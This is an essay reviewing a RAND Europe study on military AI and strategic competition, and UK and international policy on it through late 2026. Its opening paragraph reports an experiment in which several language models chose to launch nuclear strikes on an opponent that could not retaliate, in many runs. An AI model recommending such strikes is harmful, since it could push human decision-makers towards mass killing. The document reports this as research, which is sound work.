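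The language used can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a scenario in which their side could destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

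These experiments are a reason not to rely on a model's advice in a crisis, especially after asking only once. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI makes war between states more likely, because none of them tested human leaders who had an AI adviser. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the UK, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more immediate question is how AI might influence the people who make those decisions.

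### Expert judgement and the war in Iran

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. On this view, escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties much more than on whether an AI system was involved. Experts at a workshop in Washington considered how to respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and regarded a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics as the least likely and most escalatory response.

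Kunertova also cites research by Erik Lin-Greenberg which found that attacks on large drones are less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. Replacing crews with machines could therefore give leaders more room to hold back, though it could also make them more willing to take risks. The workshop, like the RAND Europe interviews, recorded only what experts expected.

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides evidence from a real conflict. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.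 The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

The war confirms that AI can help speed up attacks, and the Minab strike shows how much harm an error can do at that pace, whatever its cause turns out to be. The war doesn't test the argument about nuclear deterrence, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. It also doesn't show that AI made the American or Israeli government more willing to go to war.

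### The ten priority issues

Black and colleagues chose ten issues for urgent attention:

| Part of the framework | Priority issues |
|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and warfare; information manipulation; changes to defence productivity, mass and lethality |
| International, by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based order and its institutions; AI-enabled repression and its export; stronger non-state actors |
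| International, by type of conflict | Changes to the offence–defence balance; effects on escalation; effects on nuclear weapons |
| Wider trend | AGI, including systems whose goals conflict with human ones |

The study assessed these issues against three levels of impact. A "significant" impact could put a country at a disadvantage in sub-threshold competition, which involves hostile acts short of open war. A "severe" impact could do so in a conventional war, and a "catastrophic" one could bring catastrophe or threaten human survival. An issue can have impacts at more than one level.

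The study ranks four groups of issues highest. The first is information manipulation, which could distort military decisions in a crisis and damage politics and the economy. The second is the growing power of non-state actors, with biological weapons as the worst case. The third combines the offence–defence balance, escalation and nuclear stability, because a change in one affects the others. The fourth is the danger from any future AGI. These groups contain six of the ten issues, so a minister with a limited budget would still have to prioritise among them.

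RAND Europe deliberately gave no likelihoods. Its study distinguishes risk-based methods, which multiply the probability of an event by its impact, from methods for situations where nobody can estimate those numbers with confidence. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and has a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Its expected harm is anywhere from 1 to 100 units. A lesser danger that would do 50 units of harm and has a 40 per cent chance of happening has an expected harm of 20, so which of the two deserves more attention depends on a guess about the first one's probability.

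For now, Black and colleagues therefore favour methods that look for policies with tolerable results across many plausible futures. These methods aim to minimise regret, the gap between a policy's result and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. A crisis hotline, for example, costs little if AI never causes a nuclear scare and could be invaluable if it does. The approach suits the evidence they had, but they didn't carry out such an analysis. A ranking by impact alone will tend to place the most dramatic dangers at the top. It can help decide what to study first, but not how much to spend on each danger.

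AGI is the entry that has changed most since 2024, when the study called it "largely theoretical" and included it as a prominent but contentious topic. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports a similar estimate from Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a less demanding definition of AGI.

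These are forecasts, and current systems still have clear weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task taken from its own work. Still, a substantial chance of AGI within two years makes AGI a short-term planning problem for a defence ministry, which can take longer than that to buy equipment. The prospect of AGI could also strengthen the incentive to strike first. The 2024 study reports that crises in wargames could escalate quickly when players feared, rightly or wrongly, that AI would give their opponent a decisive advantage, and a government that thought its rival was close to AGI would have the same fear.

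## What does the study advise the UK to do, and has it been done?

Black and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first would help the UK gain more from AI, the second would hold its adversaries back, and the other six would shape how states jointly govern military AI.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Speed up adoption and build resilience at home | Field imperfect software early and improve it in use |
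| 2. Restrict adversaries' military AI, or raise its cost | Export controls on essential hardware |
| 3. Lead in sharing what is known about the risks | Talks that define problems before proposing solutions |
| 4. Build confidence with allies and competitors | A standard way to report incidents |
| 5. Build norms with many countries, firms and civil society groups | A code of conduct for testing military AI |
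| 6. Make small-group deals on nuclear and biological risks | A promise not to use AI against other states' nuclear command systems |
| 7. Use AI in verification, and find ways to verify AI | AI tools that help check compliance with arms control treaties |
| 8. Merge overlapping forums over time | A stronger role for the UN or a new institution |

### Competing at home and against rivals

Under the first recommendation, the Ministry of Defence would buy software that meets 60 to 80 per cent of a need, then improve it using feedback from users. Black and colleagues point out that governments have tried such reforms before, and that these failed because of short-term thinking, turf wars and a lack of money or senior ownership. Some of their sources also thought that armed forces at peace are too reluctant to give up older equipment to make room for AI.

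Resilience means preparing the government, the economy and the public for AI that malfunctions or that an enemy uses to disrupt elections or financial markets. The authors think governments have neglected it because no single department is responsible for it, but they don't say which department should be.

The second recommendation is a coordinated campaign by several departments, allies and private firms. It would begin with better intelligence, since countries tend to overestimate their rivals' progress in AI. Governments could then limit access to chips, data and expertise, and watch for unusual energy use that might reveal a hidden computing facility. They could also offer other countries an alternative to Chinese and Russian AI exports and help them set up democratic oversight. The study also calls for the UK and its allies to be able to degrade hostile military AI, covertly in peacetime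 or openly in war.

This campaign targets both terrorists and rival states. China and Russia might well support measures that keep AI weapons away from terrorists, but they would treat covert interference with their own systems as a hostile act.

### Building confidence and agreeing rules

The study suggests confidence-building measures to help rivals understand each other correctly, such as crisis hotlines, published doctrine and shared reporting of incidents. A state could also declare on its own that it will keep AI out of its nuclear command systems (NC3) for a time, and invite others to do the same.

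Two of the study's ideas are more unusual. In a tense period, a state could signal how much control people have over its drones. States could also avoid jamming each other's drones, so that a drone can still contact a human operator before it acts.

Some evidence supports the reasoning behind the second idea. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee found that some Ukrainian drones use AI to identify and attack targets where jamming disrupts contact with their pilots, so jamming does seem to push armed forces towards autonomy. But jamming is also a basic defence against drones, and the study lists electronic attack among the ways to stop hostile systems in war. A promise not to jam might hold for routine patrols, but probably not once an attack had begun. The weakness of the signalling idea is that the other side could not easily check whether the signal was true.

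The norms in the fifth recommendation could require or prohibit particular practices. For example, they could require a certain level of human control over a given task. Black and colleagues prefer to start with non-binding norms because states can agree on them faster and test them in practice. Companies, charities and countries without large armed forces can also take part. Black and colleagues see a danger that authoritarian governments will sign treaties, ignore them and use them to constrain states that comply. Non-binding norms reduce that danger.

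"Strategic competition in the age of AI" argues that nuclear and biological dangers are too urgent to wait for worldwide agreement, so it recommends minilateral deals, made between small groups of states for a specific purpose. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of them nuclear powers, could agree on common definitions and promise to keep a person involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. A separate group of like-minded countries could work to stop terrorists from using AI to plan attacks or acquire biological weapons.

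### Do the precedents support the proposed order?

The study proposes starting with "quick wins", meaning easier topics, non-binding promises or small groups of states. As trust grew, states could add verification, bring in more countries and eventually sign binding agreements. The study warns that the process could take decades, and it draws on several earlier cases.

The most encouraging precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. After dangerous confrontations between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of behaviour and on ways to report incidents and learn from them. Each navy could see whether the other was following the rules. An equivalent for drones could work similarly if it covered visible behaviour, such as how close a drone may come to a crewed ship, and did not try to regulate the drone's software.

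Nuclear arms control began less smoothly. American and Soviet talks in the 1950s achieved little, and it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty a year later. Black and colleagues fear that governments may also not act on military AI until there is a disaster or a near-disaster.

Controls on biological weapons developed in almost the opposite order to the one the study proposes. States opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972, added confidence-building measures only in 1986, and have never agreed on a formal verification system. In space, too, a binding treaty came early, when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. A recent British-led effort at the UN to agree on norms of responsible behaviour in space met opposition from Russia and others. The study counts that effort as a partial success because it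 brought companies and civil society groups into the discussion.

These cases support the individual tools better than the sequence. A hotline or a reporting system can be worth having even if it never leads to a treaty. A treaty may also become possible suddenly, after a shock, so it would make sense for governments to draft stronger agreements in advance.

### Why is AI harder to verify than missiles?

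Software is harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count, measure and watch a state destroy. It has no fixed number or location, and a state can copy it, hide it or change it after an inspection. States would also be reluctant to show inspectors the code of a working weapon, because an inspector who understood the code might learn how to defeat the weapon.

Black and colleagues still think it worth building an incomplete verification system and improving it over time. As an invented example, suppose each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the inspections are independent, five of them have an 83 per cent chance of catching it at least once, which might be enough to deter cheating. But if the cheating state has found one reliable way to hide its software, every inspection will fail for the same reason, and repeating them adds almost nothing. Researchers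 would need to find out which case is closer to the truth, which the study doesn't try to do.

Hardware is easier to monitor. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, large data centres, plenty of electricity and skilled people, and governments can track or restrict all of these to some extent. This gives them some control over who can build the most capable systems, but much less over how those systems are used. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a commercial chatbot or a targeting system. Controls on advanced chips may also barely affect the small models that guide cheap drones, because these need far less computing power.

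AI may be more useful for verifying other agreements, a benefit the United Kingdom also pointed out to the UN in 2025. Inspectors already know what to look for under such agreements, so AI would only have to help them find it faster.

### Can the UK compete and cooperate at once?

Adopting AI faster and acting against rivals could increase the mistrust that the study's other recommendations are meant to reduce. If the UK builds more autonomous weapons, helps deny China advanced chips and prepares to disrupt hostile systems, Chinese officials have reason to doubt its motives when it proposes a hotline.

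The recommendations conflict most directly over weaknesses in AI systems. As a confidence-building measure, the study suggests that states work to make military AI more secure, so that errors and hackers are less likely to start a war. For the campaign against adversaries, it also recommends that governments find and exploit weaknesses in hostile AI. But a government that reports a weakness to a rival loses the chance to exploit it.

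Black and colleagues recognise the general tension between competition and cooperation, and call the right balance "a delicate dance". They argue that a state needs strength to influence its adversaries, but also dialogue, trust and compromise to keep cooperation on the most serious dangers from breaking down. In their view, adopting AI faster would make the UK more credible in talks and give rivals more reason to take part.

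The Cold War shows that this can work. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement while they were still building weapons against each other. But they were roughly equal in military power, while the UK is a middle power with influence but far fewer resources than the United States or China. British progress in military AI may do little to persuade China to negotiate. The UK might have more influence as a host, an expert or an ally with access to Washington, roles that don't depend mainly on having the most AI-enabled weapons.

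The reply also leaves out what the UK should do when the two aims clash. The study doesn't say which capabilities the UK should be willing to limit if rivals accepted similar limits, or who would decide. A partial answer would be to protect a few areas from competition, above all NC3, and compete elsewhere. The proposed promise not to target nuclear command systems fits this approach, but rivals would have to believe it.

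The study gives no cost or deadline for any of its eight recommendations and doesn't name who should carry them out. That is understandable in such a short study, but it makes the advice hard to act on or assess. For example, "play a leading role" could describe almost any amount of diplomatic activity.

### What the UK has done since 2024

British policy since 2024 resembles the study's advice in many ways, but there is little evidence that the study caused it. The 2022 defence AI strategy already aimed for faster adoption, and the war in Ukraine gave ministers a strong reason to pursue it. The United Kingdom's submission to the UN mentions support for work by "organisations like RAND Europe" without naming the study. The Defence Sub-Committee's inquiry used evidence from Black, but that evidence predates the study.

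The full Defence Committee published that inquiry's report in January 2025. Witnesses had told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that the sector was dynamic but fragile, with fewer than one in five start-ups lasting four years. The committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality, and said the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. It called for better data and digital infrastructure, more AI in military education and simpler procurement. The report did not cover the ethics of autonomous weapons, which a House of Lords committee had already examined.

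In June 2025, the year after the study, the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems, alongside the Strategic Defence Review. The UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) raised this to more than £5 billion over four years and added £1.8 billion for a "digital targeting web", a network that links sensors, commanders and weapons. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence also set up Taskforce RAID to get AI to the armed forces quickly, working in periods of six to nine months. The UK Government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* called for an "urgent and decisive step change".

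The sums for AI itself are smaller. The plan gives £100 million to Taskforce RAID, £100 million to Project FRONTIER and other preparation for advanced AI, £80 million to decision tools for army commanders and £20 million to underwater surveillance. These total £300 million, about 0.1 per cent of the £298 billion the plan allots to defence over the same four years. The true share is higher, because larger programmes such as the targeting web also include AI.

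Some work also appears to be delayed. The 2025 review called for a targeting web by 2027, with a first version in 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025*. Under the 2026 plan, the web is due to reach full operating capability only between 2030 and 2035. Procurement also remains a problem. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the ministry's ten largest suppliers account for 39 per cent of its procurement budget, although much of the country's leading AI talent works in smaller, specialist firms. On 2 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* named the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies.

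The study urged the UK to get more from its allies, and two recent agreements fit that advice. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe an August 2026 deal that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy announced in September. They warn that the UK depends heavily on American technology, and that some people in Westminster fear a "kill switch". They argue that rapid investment may undermine British security unless the government also adds safeguards such as mandatory testing.

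**Responsible use.** The Ministry of Defence issued detailed instructions on dependable AI in November 2024, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on how it is applying them. Each of its major organisations now has a senior officer responsible for compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These appointments make it clearer who is accountable, but outsiders still need information about the systems themselves. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the government's secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards, though this criticism may understate the ministry's work on internal rules.

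The 2026 plan also promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and clear policies on responsible use. The ministry doesn't appear to have published the approach by early December 2026, so spending has come before the policy meant to guide it.

Progress on **resilience** is harder to judge. Chapman (2026), in *UK Budget 2026*, reports £700 million of AI investment for cyber security and sovereignty, and priority access to the electricity grid for critical data centres. Both could help the country withstand an attack or the loss of a foreign supplier. They do less to address the study's concerns about social and political shocks, such as AI-generated propaganda during an election.

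### What has happened internationally

**Restricting rivals.** The United States imposes the most important controls. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using these centres to get around limits on imports.

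The controls seem to have some effect. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. But people also get around the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). The controls may slow China's best models without much affecting its drones, and they give Beijing another grievance to raise in any talks about military AI.

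**Nuclear weapons.** The clearest step towards the study's nuclear proposals came in Lima in November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and non-binding, with no way to check compliance. It also left both countries free to use AI in early warning or in advice to leaders, so it fell well short of a moratorium on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Britain's promise to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons leaves it the same freedom, and so also falls well short of a moratorium.

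The five permanent members of the Security Council do not appear to have made a joint agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. There is also no public sign that the UK has agreed with Russia or China to report military AI incidents or to signal how much control people have over drones.

**Norms.** The REAIM summits on military AI have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final declaration, including the UK but not the United States or China. This is a problem for the study's approach, which relies on non-binding commitments being fairly easy to obtain. A treaty is much further away if the two leading powers won't sign a non-binding text.

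The study recommended common definitions as an early step, but shared vocabulary remains a problem. The United Kingdom asked the UN for "universally agreed terminology" in 2025. In October 2026, Warner and Romansky argued in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that armed forces, agencies and countries still needed a common way to talk about military AI.

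**The UN and the Paris Call.** In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, which opened a discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Governments and civil society groups then held informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Privacy International used the exchanges to press for attention to human rights in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026). The UN process is close to the inclusive, exploratory one that Black and colleagues recommended.

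The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts resemble the incident reporting the study recommended. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

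**Consolidation.** RAND Europe cited a count of more than 50 active international AI initiatives and hoped that states would eventually merge them into something simpler. So far the number of forums has grown. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the UN discussions as a new forum, and the Paris Call adds another set of promises. Every member state can take part in the UN process, so it could become the main forum if governments gave it a lasting mandate and closed some of the others or merged them into it. Until then, each new forum takes more time from the same few diplomats and experts.
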